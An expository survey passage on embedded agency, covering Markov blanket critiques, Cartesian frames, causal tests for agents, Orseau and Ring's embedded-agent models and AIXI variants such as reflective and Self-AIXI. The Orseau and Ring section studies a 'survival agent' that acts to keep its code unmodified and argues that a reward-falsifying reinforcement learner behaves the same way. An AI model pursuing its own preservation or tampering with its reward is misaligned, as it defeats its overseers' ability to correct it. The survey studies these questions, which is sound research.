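They object more broadly that the literature uses "Markov blanket" for two different things. A "Pearl blanket" is part of a scientist's model of a system, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a boundary in the world. The mathematics supports only claims about the model. Claims about a physical boundary need additional philosophical premises, and the argument then depends on those premises.

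Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, identify two definitions of a blanket in Friston's papers and prove that neither implies the other. In the first, external states do not act directly on internal or active states, and internal states do not act directly on external or sensory ones. The second is the equation above, applied to the system's long-run distribution.

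One of their counterexamples has four numbers, one of each kind. Each number drifts towards zero, receives random nudges and responds to some of the others, but the external and internal numbers never act on each other directly. In the long-run distribution, these two still have a correlation of about 0.15 when both blanket numbers are held fixed, because earlier blanket values affected them both and the present values do not fully reflect those effects.

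Biehl and colleagues also criticise the step from blankets to inference. *Free energy* here is the sum of how improbable the system's blanket and internal states are and how far the beliefs assigned to its internal states lie from the correct probabilities for the external states. Friston's original lemma was that the internal and active states move to reduce this sum. Biehl and colleagues give systems that meet both definitions of a blanket but for which no assignment of beliefs makes the lemma hold. In other systems suitable beliefs exist but can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities. They do not conclude that the general idea is worthless, and they exempt work that starts by assuming an agent that minimises free energy.

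Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that some of these observations are correct but that none refutes the principle. They say it applies only where both definitions hold and where the blanket arises because no state responds to all the others, and they concede that early versions did not make this explicit. They call the possible gap between beliefs and correct probabilities unremarkable, and relate it to the difference between exact and approximate inference. Newer versions assign beliefs to the most likely internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to this version. However, the blanket alone determines the most likely internal state, so it is unclear whether the beliefs belong to the internal states at all.

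The reply protects the principle by narrowing it, but this makes it less useful to anyone looking for agents. Friston and colleagues say they define a thing "stipulatively" by its blanket, so the theory begins with the boundary. A separate defence has a similar drawback. Raja and colleagues had objected that some interesting systems have no blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers that the probability of finding one approaches 1 in systems with very many variables, if one accepts "soft" blankets that leak a little. But if almost every large system has blankets, having one is poor evidence of agency.

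### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, make the choice of boundary an explicit part of the model. A *Cartesian frame* is a table. Its rows are the agent's options, its columns are the environment's options, and each cell holds the complete world that results from the pair. In symbols, the frame is C = (A, E, ·), where a · e is the world produced by the agent's option a and the environment's option e. For the fair, the organiser's frame could be:

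| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a tent | tent, rain, dry stalls | tent, no rain, dry stalls |
| Hire nothing | no tent, rain, wet stalls | no tent, no rain, dry stalls |

An agent can *ensure* a property if some row contains only worlds with that property, and can *prevent* it if some row contains only worlds without it. The organiser can both ensure and prevent a tent, so she controls whether there is one. She can ensure dry stalls by hiring the tent, but she can't prevent them, because both rows contain a world with dry stalls. She can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

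The same four worlds fit other tables. If we swap the rows and columns, the weather becomes the agent, since the definition doesn't require an agent to have goals. The weather can ensure rain, but it can't ensure wet stalls, because the organiser may hire a tent. We can also treat the organiser and the weather as a single agent with four options, facing an environment with only one option. That agent can ensure any of the four worlds.

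A frame contains no sensor or memory either, so what an agent can observe is defined by its options. Suppose the organiser hears a reliable forecast before deciding. Her table then has four rows: always hire, never hire, hire only if it will rain, and hire only if it will stay dry. The third row ensures that there is a tent exactly when it rains, which neither row of the smaller table does. An agent can *observe* a property if, for any two of its options, it has a third that gives the same world as the first when the property holds and the same world as the second when it doesn't.

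This suits embedded agents better than the action-percept cycle does. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adopts frames because they separate agent from environment while leaving the agent inside the world. Each cell describes a whole world, so it can also record whether the organiser's notes survive the rain or whether she changes her mind about fairs. The theory determines exactly what follows from each way of dividing the world, but the user must choose the division and decide whether anything is an agent at all.

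### A test by intervention

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a firm that would set a different price if its customers responded differently is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

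The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but because of ice it slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, left becomes the better choice.

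Kenton and colleagues call the rule that governs each variable its *mechanism*. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese. The experimenter changes either the slipperiness or the placement, keeps the other fixed, repeats the trial until the mouse has had time to learn, and checks whether its decision rule has changed. The decision rule changes in both cases.

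In the next experiment, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese regardless of where it ends up. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The mouse's response to the placement of the cheese doesn't depend on any further consequence in the model, so the procedure labels getting the cheese as the utility. Finally, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then has no reason to adapt, and its rule for choosing stops responding to the cheese, so the procedure labels the choice as a decision. In a plain chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z, no mechanism responds to another, so the procedure yields a diagram with no agents.

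Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct influence diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding are that the experimenter can set every mechanism to any deterministic rule, and that every agent then responds optimally. Strictly, measuring a mechanism would take infinitely many trials. Two known failures come from another assumption, about how decisions connect to utilities. If a person and a robot share a utility function, the procedure merges them into one agent. It can also miss an agent whose decision affects only someone else's utility.

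Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat by itself as an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions have a different effect. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools when it should heat, the thermostat still sends the signal 0.5(20 − s), so a room at 16 degrees goes to 14, then 11, then 6.5. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently for a heater of that kind. Similarly, they count a reinforcement learning training process as an agent because it would produce another policy in another environment, whereas the finished policy, once frozen, generally isn't one. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

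The test also reveals a weakness in influence diagrams. The earlier recommender, rewarded for *predicted* clicks, has the same diagram whether or not recommendations had already influenced the users in its training data. If they had, the system's policy depends on how people respond to recommendations. The ordinary diagram omits this dependence because it is between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path rule for incentives is reliable only when no mechanism except a decision rule responds to another mechanism.

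Someone still has to choose the variables. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels position as the utility, so the mouse appears to want the right-hand square for its own sake. The procedure labels position as the decision if the model leaves out the mouse's choice. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame.

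### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend that concession to agency as a whole. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking each of these properties requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

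They illustrate the boundary problem with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings depending on the activity. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network to process its observations, the boundary can be drawn around all the layers or only the last few, and the choice changes quantities such as the optimal policy. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' point about variables.

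Goals are harder still to identify, because every system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour. Deciding which goals are meaningful therefore requires a further principle, such as simplicity. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change, since a policy that responds differently to different inputs is still one fixed rule, as in the standard model.

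Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a reference frame and a proof for later work. The argument is strongest against the realist reading of Markov blankets. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote, holds that "the agent disappears" when its blanket breaks down, which makes the boundary a fact about the world. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies to Bruineberg and colleagues that there is a range of positions between treating blankets as mere tools and treating them as real boundaries. Virgo and colleagues' view that an agent's model belongs partly to the observer fits somewhere in that range.

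Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which is the weak point in their argument. They show that judging whether something is an agent requires a frame, but it doesn't follow that one frame is as good as another. Once the variables are fixed, experiments can show whether the mouse changes its rule when the cheese moves, and that the thermostat fails to adapt when the heater cools. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest that the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of usefulness could become a formal rule based on how well a frame predicts or explains. Under such a rule, the thermostat would need different frames for different questions. We can treat it as a fixed mechanism to predict tomorrow's temperature, but we have to include the designers to predict what next year's thermostats will do after heaters change.

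## What if the environment stores and runs the agent?

A modeller can also remove the boundary between agent and environment. The AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring did this in four papers from 2011 and 2012. They started with AIXI, the ideal learner that exists outside its environment, and moved its code, its memory and finally its computation into the environment.

### Code that the environment can read and change

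In the first paper, the agent can rewrite its own code and the environment can read the result. The environment can therefore make the offer described in Alignment Forum's *Simpleton Gambit*. The agent gets a larger reward than it could get in any other way, but only if it turns itself into a program that always takes the same default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, and if it was wrong about the offer, it can no longer correct the mistake. An environment in the standard model could not enforce this condition, because it receives only actions and cannot distinguish such a program from a clever agent that keeps choosing the same action.

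The second paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, lets the environment change the agent's code as well. An infinitely fast external computer runs the agent's current code, which outputs an action and a proposal for the next code. The environment then returns an observation and the code that will actually run next. The agent is now mortal, since the environment can replace it with a program that no longer pursues the agent's utility.

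Ring and Orseau then define a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. The agent benefits from learning about dangers, but they argue that in some environments it will stop exploring. Suppose it has two buttons. The first is safe, while the second may delete the agent's code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent believes strongly enough that the second button does this, it never presses that button again. If the button became harmless after the last press, the agent would never find out. They also argue, for a simplified case, that an optimal reinforcement learner that can falsify its own reward behaves exactly like a survival agent, since it only has to keep its code intact to keep receiving the maximum reward.

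### Memory that the environment can change

Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) protects the agent's code from modification but lets the environment write the agent's entire remembered history at every step. The agent then acts on whatever history the environment has written.

A deterministic agent can detect some forged memories by running its policy on the remembered observations and comparing the results with the remembered actions. If its policy is to press left after a 0 and right after a 1, a memory of pressing left after a 1 must be false.

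The environment can get around this check. It lets the agent act normally for ten steps, deletes the last five from the agent's memory, changes the last observation that remains, and repeats the process. The agent would have taken every action in the shortened record, so the record looks genuine. The record also grows by five steps per round, as the agent would expect of a real memory. The number of forgeries therefore grows in proportion to time, and the agent detects none of them.

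An agent with a reliable watch could notice the missing steps. But if the agent's behaviour is predictable, the environment can compute what the agent would have done in an invented past of the right length and write that into its memory. Orseau and Ring argue that the environment can do this without limit to reinforcement learners and to agents that try to predict their own observations, because both can settle into computable behaviour. The environment could then switch the agent's memory at every step between a past in which it saw only 0s and one in which it saw only 1s.

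Knowledge-seeking agents, which get more utility from histories they thought improbable, seem harder to fool. Orseau and Ring argue that nobody can consistently predict these agents' actions, so an environment can make only finitely many forgeries that pass both checks. They admit a gap in this argument, since the environment might turn a true history into a convincing false one without predicting anything.

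Exposed memory also gives random behaviour an advantage. Suppose an environment has two buttons and leaves the agent with the same memory after its first and second presses. From the third press on, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses a different button from the one it pressed second. Otherwise it gives no reward and leaves the same memory again. From its second press on, a deterministic agent always has the same memory, so it presses the same button and never gets a reward. An agent that tosses a coin gets a reward half the time. In the standard model, an optimal agent never needs to randomise, because its history is different at every step.

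An agent that knows its memory may be false doesn't even know how many steps have passed. It has to ask which environments would be likely to leave it with the memory it has. Orseau and Ring first answer this for an agent that only observes. They give a memory m the probability

P(m) = Σ w(q) × (total weight of the steps at which q produces m)

The sum runs over all environments q, and w(q) is the agent's prior probability for each. Earlier steps have more weight, and the weights add up to 1, so an environment that always produces m contributes its full prior probability. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an environment that runs through all possible memories and reaches m at the third step contributes an eighth of its prior.

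The calculation becomes circular once the agent acts. To choose an action, the agent must predict its own next choice, but by then it will have forgotten the present and will have to consider every past that could have led to that point. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by treating all action sequences of the same length as equally likely. They suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

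### Space-time embedding

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), expose both the agent's code and its memory to the environment. They first define a *space-embedded* agent, whose policy includes everything stored in its memory. At each step the current policy proposes a successor, and the environment determines which policy runs next. For example, a household robot might propose to keep its program unchanged, but its owner might install an update overnight. A space-embedded agent can in principle predict such an update, whereas AIXI cannot. The model also needs no separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read actions from the agent's memory and write observations into it.

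The space-embedded agent still has an outside computer that does all its calculations instantly. A *space-time-embedded* agent does not. It is a pattern of data in the environment, and the environment's own laws carry out its computations. If it takes a long time to calculate, the world changes while it does so. It may also be able to improve the hardware it runs on. Its value is

V(π<t) = Σ ρ(πt | π<t) [γt u(π1:t) + V(π1:t)]

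- πt is everything in the agent's memory at step t, including its code. π<t is the sequence of these contents before step t, and π1:t is the sequence up to and including it.
- ρ(πt | π<t) is the probability that the environment produces πt after those earlier contents. The sum runs over every possible πt.
- u scores the sequence between 0 and 1.
- γt is the weight of step t, and the weights of all steps add up to 1.
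- V(π1:t) is the value of everything that happens afterwards, which the same formula gives.

Unlike the standard model, this formula contains no choice of actions, because ρ already covers whatever the agent will "decide". Only the initial program can be chosen, and the optimal agent is the program π1 with the highest V(π1). Orseau and Ring conclude that only those who write the program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice, although the programmers are part of the environment too.

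The initial program also needs a maximum length. Without one, the best program might be infinitely long, because the formula doesn't penalise length and a longer program could store instructions for more situations. The limit represents how many bits the programmers are willing to write. After the first step, the agent can grow as far as the environment allows. The model needs no separate limit on computing time, because the environment's laws determine how much the agent can compute.

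Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and the rest of the grid can start in any state. Utility is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards.

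For example, the heart could be a two-by-two block of live cells. Each cell in the block has three live neighbours, so the block lasts forever if nothing touches it. But a *glider*, a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid, can destroy it. If there is a 1 per cent chance of this at each step, the block lasts about 100 steps on average. A seven-cell pattern called an eater can absorb a glider and survive. If an eater in the starting square stopped a quarter of the gliders, the heart would last about 133 steps on average, so this program would have a higher value under a steady weighting of the steps. The optimal program is the starting square with the highest value, out of about 10³⁰ possibilities if the square is ten cells wide. With enough room, the optimal program might have to detect gliders and move its heart out of the way.

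No cell in the square has to represent the utility function. The cells of the block and the eater follow the same rules as all the others, and only the person who compares starting squares needs to know that the heart matters. The boundary around the agent can also disappear after the first step, because the heart may drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring therefore describe πt as a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function scores. The window could cover the whole grid, and the utility might then be the total number of live cells.

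### An environment that punishes one program

When the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learner is best in every environment, even in the long run. For any given agent, Orseau and Ring define an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. As with the simpleton's offer, the environment must be able to read the agent's code.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, considers environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. Such an environment can punish an agent for something it never actually does. An environment that relied on simulated behaviour alone would still have to treat two programs alike if they behaved alike in every situation.

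Looking for a best program still makes sense despite this argument. Orseau and Ring's formula averages over environments, so an environment that targets one program counts only in proportion to its probability under ρ. But the ranking of programs depends on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it because it represents the universe we live in.

Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter raise a broader objection in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The Game of Life example supports their objection, because the formula gives a value to any starting pattern, even a motionless block, and doesn't show what distinguishes an intelligent program from a block that happens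 to be well placed. It defines what programmers should look for but gives them little help in finding it. Orseau and Ring concede that the model may be a step backward for narrow AI because it hides the interaction between agent and environment.

To prove more, a theorist has to add assumptions about the agent. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) adds to a similar model an agent that changes itself only after finding a suitable proof about the result of the change. Later models add other kinds of assumptions.

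### Agents with replaceable parts

Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis, restores part of the boundary so that ordinary learning algorithms can run in the model. An agent consists of a set of sensors, a set of available actions and a "brain", which is its learning algorithm together with whatever it has learned. Each step has three stages:

- The sensors read the state of the world. They can also read the rewards and the other agents.
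- The brain takes the sensor readings, the latest reward and the list of available actions. It returns an action and an updated brain.
- A transition rule takes the state, the agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents.

The transition rule can give a robot a camera, take away its gripper, rewrite its brain or delete the robot. The transition rule and the reward rule stay outside the world, where no agent can change them. Miles describes the model as only partially embedded.

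In Miles's main experiment, an agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid and gets a reward of 1 each time it reaches a goal, after which it returns to the start. One cell contains "whisky", which permanently raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it picks a random action nine times out of ten. Q-learning did not learn to avoid the whisky, because it estimates how good each action would be if the agent acted optimally afterwards and ignores the random actions the agent will actually take.

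Miles proposes an algorithm, *just-copy-it*, for an agent whose sensors show which moves would modify it. Before making such a move, the agent creates a copy of itself that cannot make further copies, lets the copy undergo the modification and watches the copy's rewards for a fixed time. It then deletes the copy and accepts the modification only if the copy did better than the agent had before. Over 20,000 steps, this algorithm generally got much more reward than Q-learning. In one run, however, the copy that drank the whisky happened to get more reward, so the agent drank it too.

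Two more additions to the grid show which kinds of damage an ordinary learner can repair. "Java" lowers the exploration rate to 0.05, and Q-learning learned to drink it and then avoid the whisky. "Soap" erases everything the agent has learned, including any evidence that soap is harmful, and Q-learning failed in grids that contained it. The copying agent learned to avoid soap because only the copy lost its memory. But it also avoided a useful longer-range camera, because the copy could not learn to use the extra information before the trial ended.

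The algorithm makes the generous assumptions that the agent can make a copy safely and knows in advance which moves would modify it. Miles acknowledges that soap that erased all agents' memories would defeat the algorithm. The model also allows impossible worlds, such as one in which two agents each have a sensor that shows the other sensor's reading, which leaves both readings undefined.

### A world larger than any agent

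In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) keep the agent entirely inside the environment and derive the usual boundary between the two as a special case. The big world hypothesis is that an agent's world is too large for it to learn completely, so it should keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. Researchers usually represent this by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues derive the limit from the fact that the agent occupies only part of its environment.

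They define a *universal-local environment* as one that can simulate any algorithm (universal) and in which every cell follows the same rule and depends only on a finite neighbourhood (local). The Game of Life has both properties. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its 8 neighbours, and its state two steps later depends on its current state and those of the 24 cells nearest to it. So anyone who knows a finite patch of the grid and a wide enough ring around it can work out the patch's future for a given number of steps.

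An embedded agent is such a patch, with input, output and internal cells, one rule that updates the internal cells and another that produces the outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells are exactly the ring around the internal cells, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process. This recovers the standard model in a world with no built-in boundary. But a glider about to hit the agent would then count as an input, and the damage it causes would count as an update of the internal state, so the model by itself doesn't distinguish injury from learning.

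A patch of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible internal states, so there are patterns of behaviour that it cannot produce. The environment has no such limit, which makes it larger than any agent inside it. To measure what an agent does with its limited capacity, Lewandowski and colleagues define *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Behaviour here means the agent's inputs and outputs. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour, and in the second term this program also receives the past behaviour. Interactivity is low if the agent always does the same thing, because the first term is small. It is also low if the agent acts at random, because knowing the past doesn't shorten the program. It is high when the future is complex and the past helps predict it.

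For example, an agent might record 1,000 random bits and later play them back while its inputs stay constant. A program that produces the playback needs about 1,000 bits without access to the past but only a few with it, so the agent's interactivity is nearly 1,000 bits. An agent with room for only 100 bits would have to repeat the same short recording, and its interactivity would be about 100 bits. Lewandowski and colleagues' capacity theorem shows that, in general, an agent's capacity sets both an upper and a lower bound on the highest interactivity it can sustain in the long run.

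They also propose that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, but they call this speculative. The playback example gives reason to doubt it, because a tape recorder would score highly without adapting to anything.

Nobody can compute K in general, so their experiments use prediction errors instead. They compare a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy of it. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learner's, so totals of 5 and 2 give a score of 3. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are identical and the score is 0. They state in their second theorem that an agent that maximises this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The claim about stopping follows almost directly from how they define the score, and it doesn't show that an agent with some other goal has to keep learning.

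In the experiments, the agent observes only its own actions and tries to make them score well. Lewandowski and colleagues compared deep networks that use ReLU, a common nonlinear function, with ones that use only linear functions. The linear networks kept their scores up by producing actions that resembled a slowly changing wave, which a fixed predictor can follow only for a short time. The ReLU networks' scores collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear networks raised their scores considerably, but widening the layers helped only slightly. These results concern the ability to keep learning, and they provide little evidence about embeddedness because the networks ran as ordinary programs that nothing in their surroundings could alter.

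An embedded agent can also store information outside its own cells. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that certain observations, called artifacts, reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its experiments, agents that could see paths in their surroundings needed less memory to learn a good policy. The size of an agent's internal state therefore doesn't by itself determine how much of the past it can use. But anything that moves or erases a path also changes what the agent can remember.

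## How can an agent predict a world that contains itself?

An agent that learns by ruling out hypotheses needs at least one true hypothesis. If the agent is part of its world, that hypothesis must also describe the agent, including how it will use its hypotheses to choose its next action. AIXI, the ideal learner that Orseau and Ring made part of its environment, has no such hypothesis. Since 2015, theorists have built variants of AIXI that have one.

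### What AIXI believes

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and output percepts. AIXI discards a program once its output conflicts with what AIXI observes. Suppose only two programs still fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the first program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right, and the second predicts the reverse, AIXI expects 0.8 from pressing left and 0.2 from pressing right. It plans many steps ahead in the same way.

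If one of the programs is correct, AIXI's predictions improve quickly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the standard guarantee that the total prediction error over all future steps is at most about log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the initial weight of the true environment. For a 20-bit program, whose weight is 2⁻²⁰, the bound is about 20 bits, however long the agent runs. The guarantee holds even if the environment keeps changing, as long as some program describes how it changes.

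AIXI is a dualist because none of its programs compute its own actions. A program can describe a rock that smashes the computer running AIXI in a robot, after which the robot's actions may have no effect. But AIXI still plans as if it will choose those actions by its usual rule.

### The grain-of-truth problem

AIXI cannot model another AIXI either. Its hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that never decrease. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than that, because it has to compare expected rewards over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next output. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so the guarantee no longer applies.

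The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer said that a player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give the actual course of play positive probability. In 1993 they proved that in a repeated game where everyone sees everyone's moves, Bayesian players with such beliefs eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

It is hard to give players such beliefs. Suppose each of two players has a list of policies that the other might follow, and player 1's best response to her list isn't on player 2's list. We can add it, but this changes player 2's beliefs and may change his best response to a policy that isn't on player 1's list. Adding that policy may in turn change player 1's best response. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large list that includes the best responses of players who use it.

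Two players can't predict each other by simulation, because if each runs the other's program, neither ever finishes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI would still predict almost as well as any computable predictor if the true world weren't on its list of possible worlds, but the existing proofs that it acts well all assume that the true world is on the list.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to include AIXI in its own predictions is to treat its actions as data to be predicted. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter define *joint AIXI*, which predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts with one distribution. Its hypotheses output both. Joint AIXI plans as AIXI does, using the predicted probability of each percept given the history and the next action.

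The agent's own action now changes its beliefs about the world before any percept arrives. Suppose the organiser of the village fair has two equally likely hypotheses. In one, it rains and she has a 0.8 probability of hiring a tent. In the other, it stays dry and she has a 0.2 probability of hiring one. If she hires a tent, her probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and if she doesn't, it falls to 0.2. Rain would do £1,000 of damage without a tent, and a tent costs £350. She expects to lose only £200 by going without, so she doesn't hire one. Someone who thinks tents have no effect on the weather would keep the probability at 0.5, expect to lose £500 without a tent, and hire one.

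The first way of choosing, *evidential decision theory*, treats an action as evidence about everything correlated with it. The second, *causal decision theory*, counts only what the action causes. Wyeth and Hutter note that joint AIXI's beliefs encode a form of evidential decision theory.

It had been common to assume that joint AIXI would fail to learn, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter test this with the simplest environment they can define. The agent presses 0 or 1, and its percept is a reward equal to the number it pressed. They adapt a theorem from 2011 to show that for some sequences of presses, the joint distribution never comes to reliably assign high probability to the correct next percept. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks towards zero. The original AIXI avoids this problem because one of its programs copies the action, and the probability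 of the whole run never falls below that program's weight.

The presses in this theorem are adversarial, meaning they form the worst possible sequence for the predictor, one that no program can generate. The joint distribution has to model the presses as well as the percepts, and the predictor can miss a pattern in every second symbol when the symbols in between are this complex.

*Normalisation* is a simple repair for this case. The joint distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of its programs stop producing output. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1. For example, if a correct percept has probability 0.60, a wrong one has 0.01 and the remaining 0.39 belongs to programs that stop, normalisation raises the probability of the correct percept to 0.60/0.61, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised distribution eventually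 predicts any deterministic environment in its class correctly, even if an adversary chooses the actions. In the copying environment, then, the joint distribution's lasting error comes mostly from the probability it assigns to the sequence ending, not to the wrong percept. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to random environments, but the question is open.

Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions. In the copying environment, the best behaviour is to press 1 forever. A program can easily generate that sequence, so the joint distribution would learn it. But nobody has proved that joint AIXI would settle on this behaviour, or that it would avoid the bad sequences. Joint AIXI still lacks a grain of truth, because its choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can describe.

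### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle can answer such questions about programs but not about machines that use the oracle. Those need a stronger oracle, which has the same limit, so the oracles form an endless hierarchy. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano replaced the hierarchy with a single *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about machines that can consult that same oracle, such as whether a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than q.

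An agent that predicts its own behavior seems to face a paradox. Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes, the machine outputs 0, and if it answers no, the machine outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and when the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may give either answer.

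The same trick works in games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who could predict the other's move would always win, but the players can't both win. This conflict disappears at the Nash equilibrium, where both play each move with probability one third. Demski and Garrabrant explain that game theory normally has to treat players as a special kind of object to get this result, whereas with a reflective oracle they are computations like everything else in the world.

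*Reflective AIXI* considers all environments that a machine with such an oracle can generate. It can use the oracle to compare the expected rewards of two actions, so it is also a machine with that oracle. A world that contains several reflective AIXIs is therefore among the environments each of them considers. This solves the grain-of-truth problem for agents that, like the original AIXI, hold beliefs only about their environment.

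Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually converge on the oracle's answers, although it generally can't tell how close it is. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, partly because it suggests a way to approximate AIXI. But they call its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation. It isn't clear how such an agent would reason about improving itself, since more computing power wouldn't help it.

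### Self-AIXI

AIXI doesn't need to predict its own behaviour, because it plans every future action in advance. *Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues defined in 2023, replaces most of that planning with predictions of its own actions. It has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which policy it is following. At each step, it estimates the reward that would follow each possible action if it then behaved as its beliefs about its policy predict, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

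This amounts to planning one step ahead, but the effective horizon can grow. The agent first improves on its predicted behaviour by planning one step. Its self-model then learns to predict this improved behaviour, so planning one more step is equivalent to planning two, and the process repeats. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI ends up behaving like AIXI.

One assumption is that the policies the agent considers include the one it follows. This is the grain-of-truth problem again. Catt and colleagues did not show that their agent meets this condition, but in 2025 Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues separately showed that reflective oracles provide a suitable class of policies. Another assumption limits how much worse the self-model may be after an arbitrary action than after the actions it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues showed that this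 assumption fails for their version of AIXI's simplicity-weighted beliefs.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) say they can prove without such special assumptions that Self-AIXI eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best attainable reward. Their main subject is a new agent, AIQI, which doesn't model its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each available action over a fixed number of steps and usually picks the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. They prove that AIQI also comes within any chosen margin of the best attainable reward if its settings are right and its predictor has a grain of truth.

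AIQI still faces self-reference even without a world model. The rewards that follow an action depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictor. The predictor's hypotheses must therefore include the true pattern of rewards under a policy built from the predictor itself. Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to meet this condition.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment. Its actions update only its beliefs about its own policy, and its percepts update only its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues' *embedded Bayesian agent* instead uses both its actions and its percepts to update a single set of beliefs about which *universe* it is in, where a universe consists of a policy for the agent and an environment. Like joint AIXI, it chooses evidentially, using the probability of each percept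 given the action.

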